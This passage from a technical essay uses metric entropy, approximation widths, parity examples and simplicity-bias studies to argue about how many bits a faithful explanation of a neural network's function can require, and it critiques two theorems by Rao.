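Each of these functions is 1-Lipschitz. Inside a cell, the slope is at most 1. If $x$ and $y$ lie in different cells, the straight path between them leaves the first cell and enters the second, and the function is zero at both crossings. The output therefore changes by at most the length of the path inside those two cells.

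There are $2^{m^d}$ ways to choose the signs. Two functions with different signs in some cell differ by $1/m$ at its center, so no explanation can be closer than $1/(2m)$ to both. At a tolerance below $1/(2m)$, each function therefore needs its own text. Only $2^{m^d}-1$ texts have fewer than $m^d$ bits, so at least one function needs $m^d$ bits or more.

At a tolerance of 0.1, we can use $m=4$, because the tents then have a height of 0.125. (With $m=5$ they would be exactly 0.1 high, and "always output 0" would explain them all.) This gives:

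| Number of inputs | Bits that some 1-Lipschitz function needs at tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 million |
| 11 | 4.2 million |
| 12 | 16.8 million |
| 20 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ |
| 784 | about $10^{472}$ |

With ten or eleven inputs, the lower bound allows a book-length explanation. With twelve or more, some 1-Lipschitz function has no human-sized explanation at this tolerance. At twenty, the bound is about four times the size of the 70-billion-parameter network's file at four bits per parameter, so no network of that size could need an explanation that long. The last row is for a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is tiny by modern standards.

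The number of bits depends on $L$ and $\delta$ only through their ratio $L/\delta$. Letting the functions change ten times as fast has the same effect as cutting the tolerance to a tenth, and either change multiplies the number of bits by about $10^d$.

The functions that require this many bits are nearly flat. "Always output 0" is never wrong by more than 0.125 on any of them, and the million or more bits are needed to reduce that error to 0.1. If all inputs are equally likely, the average error of "always output 0" is much smaller, because a tent's average height is its peak divided by $d+1$, which is 0.011 for $d=10$ and 0.00016 for $d=784$. These functions are hard to explain because the error must be small at every input, including the center of every cell.

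The construction works in any space of inputs, not just a cube. Lanthaler puts tents of height $3\delta$ around points at least $6\delta$ apart, and finds that the 1-Lipschitz functions need at least as many bits as the number of balls of radius $6\delta$ needed to cover the space. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) gives an upper bound of $\log_2(8/\delta)$ bits for each ball of radius $\delta/8$, if outputs lie between 0 and 1. So the number of bits is roughly the number of inputs that are noticeably different from one another, which in a cube grows exponentially with the dimension.

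Some networks take a whole function as input, such as the initial state of a physical system. The number of distinguishable inputs can then be exponential in a power of $1/\delta$, and Lanthaler shows that the number of bits needed also grows exponentially.

### An upper bound of the same form

Entropy bounds for Lipschitz classes go back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). For the cube, Carnegie Mellon University's *Statistical OT Lecture 8* has a short proof that the lower bound has the right form. The proof also cuts the cube into cells, but uses them to describe an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function by one rounded value per cell.

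Neighboring cells have similar values, so recording how each value differs from its neighbor's takes fewer bits than writing it out in full. With the lecture's cell size and rounding step, neighboring values differ by at most two steps up or down. The difference therefore has five possible values, which takes about 2.3 bits per cell, however small the tolerance. The total number of bits is at most a constant times $(4\sqrt d/\delta)^d$. The $\sqrt d$ appears because the lecture uses the ordinary straight-line distance between inputs.

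When distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, the same idea gives a bound we can compare with the one from the tents. We round the function's value at the center of each cell to the nearest multiple of $1/m$. The rounding and the distance from the center each add at most $1/(2m)$ to the error, so the total is at most $1/m$. Neighboring values now differ by at most one step, so each new value has three possibilities, which takes about 1.6 bits per cell.

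At a tolerance of 0.1, this takes ten cells along each side. A function of ten inputs then needs about 16 billion bits, plus a few for the value in the first cell. The true requirement for the class lies between this and the million bits from the tents. Both bounds have the form $(c/\delta)^d$, but $c$ is about 1/2 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper, and raising it to the tenth power makes the gap wide.

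### Rao's two theorems about Lipschitz functions

Rao has an upper and a lower bound for explaining a Lipschitz function on the cube, using straight-line distance. The upper bound, Theorem 3.2, applies to every $L$-Lipschitz function $f$:

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\left(\left(\tfrac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log\tfrac{L}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most $\delta$. The proof stores the value at the center of each cell and spends about $\log(L/\delta)$ bits on each. As the lecture shows, the logarithm is unnecessary if one stores the differences between neighbors instead.

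This theorem is correct for a fixed number of inputs $d$, but the notation hides a factor of $(\sqrt d/2)^d$. Rao then uses the result to describe how explanations grow with $d$, but the hidden factor also grows with $d$. With 784 inputs, it is $14^{784}$, or more than $10^{898}$.

Theorem 3.4, the lower bound, has a more serious problem. According to it, every explanation $g$ of at most $k$ bits has a worst-case error of

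$$\mathcal E_\infty(f,g) = \Omega\left(L\cdot 2^{-k/d}\right)$$

for any $L$-Lipschitz function $f$. But a constant function is $L$-Lipschitz for every $L$, and a few words explain it with no error at all.

The proof has two errors. First, Rao argues that a $k$-bit explanation can divide the cube into at most $2^{k+1}$ regions and must be constant on each. But $2^{k+1}$ bounds the number of explanations, not the number of values one explanation can output. For example, "output the first coordinate" is a short explanation with infinitely many values. Second, Rao assumes that $f$ varies within a region as much as its Lipschitz constant allows, but the constant is only an upper bound on the variation. Requiring $f$ to have slope $L$ somewhere wouldn't fix the theorem, because the first coordinate has slope 1 and a one-line explanation.

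Even if the theorem were true, it would be far too weak to support Rao's conclusion that the exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable. Solving for $k$ gives only about $d\log_2(L/\delta)$ bits, which is linear in $d$. For 784 inputs and $L/\delta=10$, that is about 2,600 bits, less than it takes to store a paragraph of text.

The conclusion itself is right if one states it for the class instead of for each function. Using tents of slope $L$,

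$$\max_{f\ \text{is}\ L\text{-Lipschitz}} \kappa_f(\delta)\ \gtrsim\ \left(\tfrac{L}{2\delta}\right)^d,$$

so some member of the class needs about that many bits. This covers Rao's setting too, because the largest coordinate difference is never more than the straight-line distance, and the tent functions are therefore Lipschitz for both.

Most of the tent functions are about this hard to describe, because a tent function with random signs changes slowly but still encodes a table of coin tosses, one per cell.

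*Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (Matt, Riegler and Voigtlaender, 2026) proves something similar for a much wider range of classes, including all closed, bounded and convex ones whose entropy grows like a power of $1/\delta$. For 1-Lipschitz functions with bounded outputs, $n$ bits allow an error of roughly $n^{-1/d}$. Matt and colleagues construct a probability distribution over the class under which, for any fixed encoding, the functions whose error falls at a faster power of $n$ have probability zero. But training need not pick functions from that distribution, and the exceptions include every function that a finite program computes exactly.

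### Smoother functions need fewer bits

Tents have sharp peaks and creases. If a function's slope must also change gradually, the function can't rise and fall as much within a small cell, so there are fewer distinguishable functions.

Suppose that all derivatives up to order $r$ stay below a fixed limit. Halving the width of a bump without changing its height multiplies its $r$-th derivative by $2^r$, so a bump of width $1/m$ can only be about $m^{-r}$ high. To stay above a tolerance of $\delta$, the cells can therefore be no smaller than about $\delta^{1/r}$, which leaves about $\delta^{-d/r}$ of them. One sign per cell then gives

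$$H(\mathcal F,\delta) \approx \left(\tfrac1\delta\right)^{d/r}$$

up to a constant that depends on $d$, $r$ and the limit on the derivatives. *Sampling, Metric Entropy and Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) lists this as the true order of growth for worst-case error, so no cleverer construction can raise the exponent.

Mao and Xu quote the corresponding theorem of Birman and Solomyak for Sobolev classes, which limit the mean square of the derivatives instead of their maximum size. With $m$ bits, the smallest achievable root-mean-square error over such a class is of order $m^{-r/d}$, which is the same relation solved for the error. So for a fixed number of inputs, averaging over the cube doesn't change the exponent, though the flat tents suggest it can change the constant a great deal.

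At a tolerance of 0.01, the powers alone are:

| Order of bounded derivatives | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{1568}$ |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{784}$ |
| 10 | $10^{2}$ | $10^{157}$ |

These figures are useful only for comparison, since the missing constants can be huge or tiny. They show that smoothness helps a lot only when $r$ is comparable to the number of inputs. For the small image, the power falls below a million only if derivatives up to order 262 are bounded. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and copy positive ones. These networks compute functions with creases like those of the tents, so the functions don't even have two bounded derivatives.

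Analytic functions are smoother still, because a power series describes them completely near each point. Suppose a function of one input between $-1$ and 1 has a power series whose $k$-th coefficient is at most $2^{-k}$. Describing it to within about a millionth, or $2^{-20}$, takes roughly 20 binary digits of the first coefficient, 19 of the second, and so on down to one digit of the twentieth. Later coefficients are too small to matter much. The total is 210 bits, plus a few more to control the rounding errors. By the tent argument, some 1-Lipschitz function of one input needs nearly half a million bits at the same tolerance.

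Under natural conditions, the entropy of analytic functions with $d$ inputs grows like $(\log 1/\delta)^{d+1}$. *New solution of a problem of Kolmogorov on width asymptotics* (2019) credits this result to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov. One factor of the logarithm comes from the number of digits in each coefficient, and the other $d$ factors come from the number of coefficients. For a wide range of domains, Finski shows that the constant in front is $2C/(d+1)!$, where the relative capacity $C$ depends on the region where the explanation must be accurate and on the larger region to which the functions extend.

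As the tolerance $\delta$ shrinks, any power of $\log(1/\delta)$ eventually becomes far smaller than any positive power of $1/\delta$. Mao and Xu argue that the limit depends on entropy rather than on dimension itself, and that networks seem to escape the curse of dimensionality on some classes, such as Barron functions, because those classes have less entropy. Even for analytic functions, though, the number of inputs remains in the exponent, and it matters at ordinary tolerances. A polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients in one variable and about 30 million in ten.

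## Widths and approximation rates: how many parameters a faithful copy needs

Polynomials, tables of values, weighted sums of features and neural networks all describe functions by lists of numbers. Approximation theorists usually measure the size of such a description by its number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and study how fast the error falls as parameters are added. This rate depends on the format and on how much information each parameter is allowed to hold.

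### Features chosen in advance

Suppose someone chooses $n$ functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, called features, before seeing the function $f$ that needs explaining. To explain $f$, they then only have to give $n$ coefficients. The Kolmogorov $n$-width of a class is the worst error over the class with the best possible choice of features:

$$d_n(\mathcal F)=\inf_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \inf_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\Big\|f-\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\phi_i\Big\|.$$

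In *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers*, Baxter and Bartlett (2025) report that approximating functions on the cube with a bounded first derivative to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least $1/\varepsilon^d$ features, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion features, ignoring constants. They add that small sets of features work for some problems with many inputs, such as face recognition, so this class must contain far more functions than those problems need.

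### Parameters that depend continuously on the function

Parameters can do more than multiply fixed features. In a neural network, for example, they also determine what the features are. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli studied a width that allows for this. One map, $a$, turns each function into $n$ numbers, and another, $M$, turns the numbers back into a function. Both can be as complicated as one likes, but they must be continuous, so a slight change in the function can change the numbers only slightly:

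$$d_n^{\,\mathrm{cont}}(\mathcal F)=\inf_{a,\,M}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \|f-M(a(f))\|.$$

Even with this freedom, a faithful copy still needs exponentially many parameters, which we can show using the tents from the previous section. There, each of the $m^d$ tents pointed up or down at full height. Now let each tent have any height between $-1/(2m)$ and $1/(2m)$. The resulting functions are still 1-Lipschitz. Those with at least one tent at full height form the surface of an $m^d$-dimensional cube, which we can deform into a sphere.

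The Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any continuous rule assigning fewer than $m^d$ numbers to each point of this surface gives the same numbers to some pair of opposite points. For example, at any moment some pair of opposite points on Earth has the same temperature and pressure. Here, opposite points are a function $f$ and its mirror image $-f$. Since the numbers determine the explanation, some such pair gets the same explanation. The two functions differ by $1/m$ at the peak of a full-height tent, so the explanation is wrong by at least $1/(2m)$ for one of them.

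With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, we can again take $m=4$, so any continuous method needs at least 1.05 million parameters. This bound also applies to methods that use features chosen in advance, because one can always choose nearly optimal coefficients continuously.

Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, give a simple method that achieves the best possible exponent. It stores the function's values at $N$ reference inputs. For a new input, each stored value gives an upper and a lower bound, since the function can change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. The prediction is the midpoint between the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound. If the stored values are exact, the error is of order $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and a ReLU network with a number of nonzero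 weights proportional to $N$ can compute the same predictions. A person could easily follow this kind of explanation, a list of examples and one rule, but in ten dimensions the list would be far too long.

Smoother functions need fewer parameters. For Sobolev classes with $r$ derivatives, Mao and Xu give the classical rate for the root-mean-square error of polynomials with $N$ coefficients:

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ N^{-r/d}.$$

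For functions of 100 inputs with two derivatives, ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires $N^{-2/100}=0.1$, so $N=10^{50}$ parameters. Halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Polynomials are also unmanageable here, since even one that is at most linear in each of the 100 variables has $2^{100}$ coefficients, about $10^{30}$.

### Three parameters for every continuous function

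Without the continuity condition, none of these lower bounds on the number of parameters holds. Mao and Xu give a striking example, simplified from earlier work by others. The formula

$$g(x)=\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down, has three parameters, and it can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1.

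For example, if $\theta_3=1000$, we can cut the interval into a thousand equal pieces, and $\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor$ is the number of the piece that contains $x$. The function $g$ is constant on each piece. The inner cosine assigns the pieces the values $\cos 0$, $\cos 1$, $\cos 2$ and so on. A linear combination of these values with integer coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero.

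Multiplying the thousand inner values by $\theta_2$ gives a thousand angles. As $\theta_2$ grows, these angles change at unrelated speeds, so they eventually come close to every possible combination of angles. Therefore, for any thousand target values between $-1$ and 1, some value of $\theta_2$ brings the outer cosine's thousand outputs close to those targets. The last parameter, $\theta_1$, sets the overall scale.

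The formula stores the description in the digits of $\theta_2$ without making it shorter. Suppose each of the thousand pieces can have one of 100 distinguishable heights. There are $100^{1000}=10^{2000}$ combinations, and each needs its own $\theta_2$, so a typical $\theta_2$ has about 2,000 digits. A plain table with two digits per piece is just as short and far easier to use.

Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2021) show in *Lipschitz widths* that one parameter is enough if the function it selects can change quickly enough as the parameter varies. Their construction uses a finite list of functions, chosen so that every member of the class is within $\delta$ of some function on the list. The listed functions are placed at equal distances along a line, and each is blended gradually into the next, so a single number giving a position on the line selects a function. However, if the list has $2^m$ entries,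 that number must be accurate to about $m$ binary digits. For the 1-Lipschitz functions of ten inputs, at a tolerance of 0.1, $m$ is more than a million.

### Deep networks and the doubled rate

Deep ReLU networks use the same loophole in a milder form. With fixed width and increasing depth, they reach an error of about $N^{-2r/d}$ on Sobolev classes, where the exponent is twice the classical one. In the example with 100 inputs, $10^{25}$ weights would be enough instead of $10^{50}$.

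The advantage disappears when size is measured in bits instead of weights. By the entropy bound in the previous section, $m$ bits can't bring the worst error over the class below the order of $m^{-r/d}$. To reach an error of $N^{-2r/d}$, the network must therefore hold about $N^2$ bits, or $N$ bits in each of its $N$ weights. In the example, this means $10^{25}$ weights with $10^{25}$ bits each, which is again $10^{50}$ bits in total. A network with four bits per weight can't store that much in each weight, so its worst error can't shrink faster than the classical rate of $N^{-r/d}$.

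If each of the $n$ layers can multiply a small change by a large factor, a rounding error in an early weight can become very large by the time it reaches the output. The known construction also uses weights that may be exponentially large in the depth. Mao and Xu estimate that about $N^2$ bits per weight, or $N^3$ bits in total, are enough to keep the rounding errors harmless. With $N_b$ total bits, the error is then $N_b^{-2r/(3d)}$, so by this measure the guarantee for deep networks is worse than the one for polynomials. Mao and Xu note that a better construction might narrow the gap.

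Polynomial coefficients need only about $(1+r/d)\log_2 N$ bits each, plus a constant. Even with $10^{50}$ coefficients, that is about 170 bits each, so for polynomials it makes little difference whether we count parameters or bits.

### Limiting how sensitive the description is

Another way to close the loophole is to limit how much the function may change when the parameters change. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk define the Lipschitz width for this purpose. The parameters form a list $y$ of $n$ numbers in a ball of radius 1, and a map $\Phi$ turns them into a function. Moving the parameters by a distance $\eta$ may change the function by at most $\gamma\eta$:

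$$d_n^{\gamma}(\mathcal F)=\inf_{\Phi\ \text{is}\ \gamma\text{-Lipschitz}}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \inf_{\|y\|\le1}\|f-\Phi(y)\|.$$

The definition also allows the best way of measuring distance between parameters. The parameter $y$ doesn't have to depend continuously on $f$.

A limit on $\gamma$ is in effect a limit on the number of useful digits. Suppose a map with sensitivity $\gamma$ reaches every function in the class with an error of at most $\delta$. We can round the parameters to a grid with spacing fine enough that rounding moves them by at most $\delta/\gamma$, which adds at most $\delta$ to the error. At most $(1+2\gamma/\delta)^n$ rounded lists are enough for this, so by the definition of metric entropy $H$,

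$$n\ \ge\ \frac{H(\mathcal F,2\delta)}{\log_2(1+2\gamma/\delta)}.$$

For 1-Lipschitz functions of ten inputs, the tents gave an entropy of at least 1.05 million bits at a tolerance of 0.1. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=1$, a description therefore needs at least 196,000 parameters. Allowing a thousand times the sensitivity lowers this bound only to about 69,000, because it depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$.

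Petrova and Wojtaszczyk also prove a bound in the other direction. If $\gamma$ is $2^k$ times the error of the best single function for the whole class, then $n$ parameters can approximate the class at least as well as $kn$ bits can. Their proof divides the cube of possible parameters into $2^{kn}$ small cubes and puts one function from a good list at the center of each, so each parameter encodes $k$ bits.

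This also explains the doubled exponent of deep networks. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk show that in a ReLU network with $n$ layers of fixed width and weights no larger than 1, the sensitivity can grow exponentially with $n$. Each parameter can then encode about $n$ bits, and all the parameters together can encode about $n^2$. If $m$ bits allow an error of $m^{-\alpha}$, then $n^2$ bits allow an error of $n^{-2\alpha}$.

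In a follow-up, *Limitations on approximation by deep and shallow neural networks* (2022), Petrova and Wojtaszczyk prove that deep networks can't do better than this, apart from logarithmic factors, if their weights grow no faster than a power of the depth. For networks with one hidden layer, the sensitivity grows only like a power of the width $W$, so each weight carries about $\log W$ bits and the exponent doesn't double. These results hold for any compact class of functions, smooth or not.

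### Carl's inequality

For features chosen in advance, Carl's inequality relates the width to the entropy. Liu and Shen's version applies to classes obtained by applying a compact linear operator to a unit ball, which include the usual smoothness classes. If $n$ features reach an error of at most $An^{-s}$ for every $n$, then $n$ bits reach an error of at most a constant times $n^{-s}$. The constant depends on $s$, $A$ and the size of the class, but not on $n$.

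Rounding the coefficients would nearly prove this, but each would take about $\log n$ bits, making the result weaker by a logarithmic factor. Using more digits for the coefficients of the most important features avoids this loss, as it did for the power series in the previous section.

The contrapositive of the inequality turns an entropy bound into a bound on features. If describing a class with $n$ bits leaves an error of order $n^{-s}$, then approximating it with $n$ features can't achieve a better exponent.

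A class with low entropy may still need many features. If every member of the class is within a given tolerance of one of $2^m$ functions, those functions can serve as the features. So $2^m$ features always suffice where $m$ bits do, a bound Liu and Shen also record. This bound allows the number of features needed to be exponentially larger than the number of bits, and for some important classes it is.

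### Barron functions

For some classes of functions, the number of parameters needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$. The standard example is the class of Barron functions. A neuron is a function $h(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is an activation function with values between $-1$ and $1$. A Barron function is a weighted sum of any number of neurons, where the absolute values of the weights on the neurons add up to at most some number $B$, or a limit of such sums.

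Barron's original condition was about frequencies. If $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, it requires

$$\int|\hat f(\xi)|\,|\xi|\,d\xi$$

to be finite, so the function can't contain too much rapid oscillation. As Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, explain, this integral bounds $B$ up to a constant for the S-shaped activation functions that Barron studied.

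A sampling argument, which Siegel and Xu trace to Maurey, shows that a few neurons are enough to approximate a function $f=\sum_i a_ih_i$ with $\sum_i|a_i|=B$. We can draw a neuron at random, choosing $h_i$ with probability $|a_i|/B$, and multiply it by $B$ if $a_i$ is positive or $-B$ if it is negative. The expected value of the result at every input $x$ is $f(x)$.

Draw $N$ neurons in this way and average them. The value of a single draw is never larger than $B$ in size, so its variance is at most $B^2$, and the variance of the average is at most $B^2/N$. This holds at every input, so it also holds on average over any distribution of inputs. Since the expected mean-square error is at most $B^2/N$, at least one set of $N$ neurons has an error no larger than that. Its root-mean-square error is at most

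$$\frac{B}{\sqrt N}.$$

With $B=1$, getting the error down to 0.1 takes 100 neurons, whatever the number of inputs. For the same reason, the sample size an opinion poll needs doesn't depend on the size of the country.

For 100 inputs, each neuron has 100 weights, an offset and a sign. At 16 bits per number, the whole description takes about 160,000 bits, a small fraction of the text of a book. But the guarantee covers the average error over a distribution, and the best set of neurons may depend on that distribution. For ReLU neurons, Siegel and Xu also report rates for the worst-case error, with constants that can depend on the number of inputs.

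The sampling argument is nearly the best possible when there are many inputs. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Siegel and Xu show that the best exponent for the root-mean-square error is

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ N^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d}}.$$

With 100 inputs, the exponent is 0.515 instead of 0.5. The entropy numbers of the class fall at the same rate, so no other language of explanation could achieve a better exponent when the explanation's size is measured in bits.

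With features chosen in advance, the error on this class falls only like $n^{-3/(2d)}$. Reaching an error of 0.1 with 100 inputs then takes $10^{67}$ features, ignoring constants, compared with 100 neurons chosen to suit the function.

Mao and Xu's rates imply that, for 100 inputs, the entropy numbers of this class fall as fast as those of a Sobolev class with 51.5 derivatives (fractional derivatives make sense here). Features chosen in advance do reach the exponent 0.515 for that Sobolev class. So the two classes can need similar numbers of bits even though, with features chosen in advance, the Sobolev class needs about a hundred features and this class needs $10^{67}$.

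The number $B$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. By the sampling bound, an error of 0.1 takes $(B/0.1)^2$ neurons, which is 100 million when $B=1000$. For many functions of many inputs, $B$ must be far larger. As we saw, some functions of 100 inputs with two derivatives need about $10^{50}$ bits at an error of 0.1. A neuron takes roughly $10^4$ bits at a hundred bits per number, so these functions need about $10^{46}$ neurons. By the sampling bound, their $B$ must be around $10^{22}$.

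*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that even infinitely wide networks suffer from the curse of dimensionality on general Lipschitz functions. The guarantee of 100 neurons is therefore useful only if there is reason to expect a moderate $B$.

### Functions built from small parts

Another way to avoid exponential growth in parameters is to build a function from parts that each have few inputs. Suppose the function has 64 inputs. First, 32 smaller functions combine separate pairs of inputs, each producing one number between 0 and 1. Then 16 functions combine those numbers in pairs, and so on, until a single number is left after six rounds, using 63 smaller functions in all.

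If each part is 1-Lipschitz, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, it does not enlarge errors in its inputs, so each round adds only its own error. Describing every part to within 1/60 is then enough to keep the total error below 0.1.

The cell-by-cell method from the previous section does this with a 60-by-60 grid of cells on a square for each part, or 3,600 cells at about 1.6 bits per cell. The 63 parts together take about 360,000 bits. Without the tournament structure, some 1-Lipschitz functions of 64 inputs need at least $4^{64}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) bits at the same tolerance.

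The advantage shrinks if the parts are steeper. If each part can double an error in its inputs, an error from the first round grows 32-fold by the end, and each part must be accurate to within 0.1/63. The description then needs 1,260 cells along each side and takes about 160 million bits, more than thirty books. Its length still grows much more slowly than exponentially with the number of inputs, but it is too long for a person to take in.

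An explanation has to use such a structure to benefit from it. Hong and colleagues note that freezing a network's hidden features, so that only the final coefficients can change, can give strictly worse approximation rates on such compositional functions.

### The parity example

Parities show how much the format matters, without unspecified constants. An input consists of 30 bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$. The parity of a set of positions is the product of the bits there, which is $-1$ when an odd number of them are $-1$. There are $2^{30}$ parities, or about 1.07 billion, and 30 bits are enough to specify any of them by marking each position as included or not.

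| Format | Size |
|---|---|
| List of included positions | 30 bits |
| Threshold neurons chosen for one parity | at most 31 neurons |
| Fixed features for all parities, error 0.71 | over 500 million features |
| Decision tree for the parity of all 30 bits | 1.07 billion leaves |

The count of fixed features follows from a property of parities that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) use for several related results in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so their product averages zero. Geometrically, they are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

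Now take any $N$ features, and for each parity ask what share of its mean square a weighted sum of them can capture. Because the parities are perpendicular, these shares add up to at most $N$. A root-mean-square error of 0.71 means capturing a share of at least $1-0.71^2$, or about 0.496. For all the parities to reach this,

$$N\ \ge\ 0.496\cdot2^{30}\ \approx\ 532\ \text{million}.$$

Even this many features would leave a large error, since always outputting 0 has an error of 1. The gap between features and bits for the parities is also within a factor of about two of the largest possible, because $2^{30}$ features are always enough for $2^{30}$ functions.

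Fixed features are impractical even for parities of only a few bits. According to *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), no linear model of polynomial size can approximate that whole family, while neural networks trained by gradient descent can learn it under certain input distributions.

Networks succeed because their features can be chosen after the parity is known. The parity of $k$ bits depends only on their sum, which has $k+1$ possible values. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses this to write the parity with $k+1$ features. In one such construction, each neuron switches on when the sum passes a threshold, and alternating coefficients flip the output each time. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) similarly relies on the fact that ReLU networks with one hidden layer need only polynomial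 width for parities.

A decision tree reads one bit at a time and gives an answer at each leaf. To compute the parity of 30 bits, it has to read every bit, because flipping an unread bit would reverse the right answer. Each leaf then covers a single input, so the tree needs $2^{30}$ leaves. Allowing errors barely helps, because a leaf reached without reading every bit is right for exactly half of its inputs. A tree with a million leaves can read all the bits for at most a million inputs, about 0.1% of them, so it is right at most 50.05% of the time.

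Any parity can be written in a single line, even though trees and weighted sums of fixed features give no human-sized explanation of it. A width bound applies to one language of explanation, such as weighted sums of fixed features or numbers that vary continuously with the function, while an entropy bound applies to every language. For the parities, the entropy bound is 30 bits, which is exactly the length of the list of positions. The bound from the tents is also an entropy bound, so no change of format can help with the 1-Lipschitz functions that were too long to explain there.

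## Why a bound for a class does not settle the case of one trained network

Some 1-Lipschitz functions of many inputs have no human-sized explanation at a small tolerance, whatever the format. But the class of 1-Lipschitz functions also includes constant functions, and the entropy bound gives no way to check whether a particular trained network is one of the functions that have no such explanation.

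The bound applies to the maximum of $\kappa_f(\delta)$ over all $f$ in the class, so it does not determine $\kappa_f(\delta)$ for the single $f$ that the network computes. If the network were drawn at random from the tent functions, it would almost certainly be hard to describe, because most of them are. But a network has to fit in a file, and almost all tent functions are too complex to fit in one, so we cannot treat the network as a random draw.

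### The file as a ceiling

A network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each can be described exactly in $Wb$ bits plus a short description of its architecture. Rao gives an estimate of this form for neural networks, and similar ones for decision trees and rule lists. Seven billion 16-bit weights take $1.12\times10^{11}$ bits.

This is far less than the $4^{784}$ bits that some 1-Lipschitz functions of 784 inputs need at a tolerance of 0.1, so no network of this size can approximate such a function to within 0.1.

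The ceiling is still about 23,000 books of plain text, high enough that a network could be too complicated for people to understand. To see how close networks come to this ceiling, we can apply the counting argument to the networks themselves. If an architecture can compute $M$ different functions, fewer than one in a thousand of them have a description at least 11 bits shorter than $\log_2 M$.

$M$ is less than $2^{Wb}$, because different weights can give the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. In a layer of 4,096 neurons this lowers $\log_2 M$ by about 43,000 bits, which is negligible next to $10^{11}$. If other kinds of duplication are also minor, most functions that the architecture can compute need a description nearly as long as the whole file. The function of a trained network would then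 probably need one too, if training picked among the $M$ functions uniformly at random.

### Training favors simple functions

Even random weights don't make every function equally likely. Suppose the last layer of a network has 1,000 16-bit weights and no offset. If all of them are zero, the network always outputs 0, whatever its other weights are. So at least $2^{-16{,}000}$ of all weight settings produce the function that always outputs 0. In the seven-billion-weight network, a function that only one setting produces has a share of $2^{-1.12\times10^{11}}$.

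A function with a large share must have a short description. If a function's share is $P$, at most $1/P$ functions can have a share that large. A program can list all the functions in order of their shares, so naming this one takes only its position in the list:

$$K(f)\ \le\ \log_2\frac1P + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant covers the architecture and the listing program. The program would take absurdly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores that.

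The reverse, that simple functions have large shares, is an experimental finding. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) credits it to Pérez and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that the probability of a function under random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. One of their measures of complexity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through a list of the function's outputs (*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). Later work by Teney and colleagues (2024) and Mingard and colleagues (2025) supports the finding.

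Training changes the odds further. Pakman and colleagues compared gradient descent, the usual training method, with choosing weights at random until the network fits the training data. Sampling that way directly would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible weight settings reach each level of accuracy. Their networks classified small images, and each weight could take only two values.

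With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the typical random network that fit all of them classified 28.5% of new digits correctly. A random choice among all functions that fit the 30 digits would get about 10% right, since there are ten possible answers. Networks trained by gradient descent got 58.7% right. With 600 training digits and the same architecture, random networks that fit the data got 75.0% right and those trained by gradient descent got 88.5%. So the architecture favors functions that generalize, and gradient descent improves generalization further, though its advantage mostly shrinks with more data.

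Not all neural networks prefer simple functions. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the choice of activation function can strengthen or weaken this preference, which can be a disadvantage, for instance when a network has to represent sharp edges in an image. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks with special activation functions that make them prefer complex functions. It also cites a finding that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, prefer simplicity so strongly that they fail to learn from some noisy data.

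All this is good evidence against treating a trained network as a typical member of its class, but it doesn't show that the network is simple enough for a person to understand. At best, training finds a simple function among those that fit the data. If the data contain billions of bits of facts that follow no short rule, even the simplest function that fits them all will have a long description. Training's bias toward simple functions doesn't tell us how much a real network has memorized, so that has to be measured.

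### Counting linear regions

Counting linear regions is another way to compare what networks could compute with what they do compute. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or copies its input. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network computes one linear formula, so a ReLU network divides its input space into regions with one formula each.

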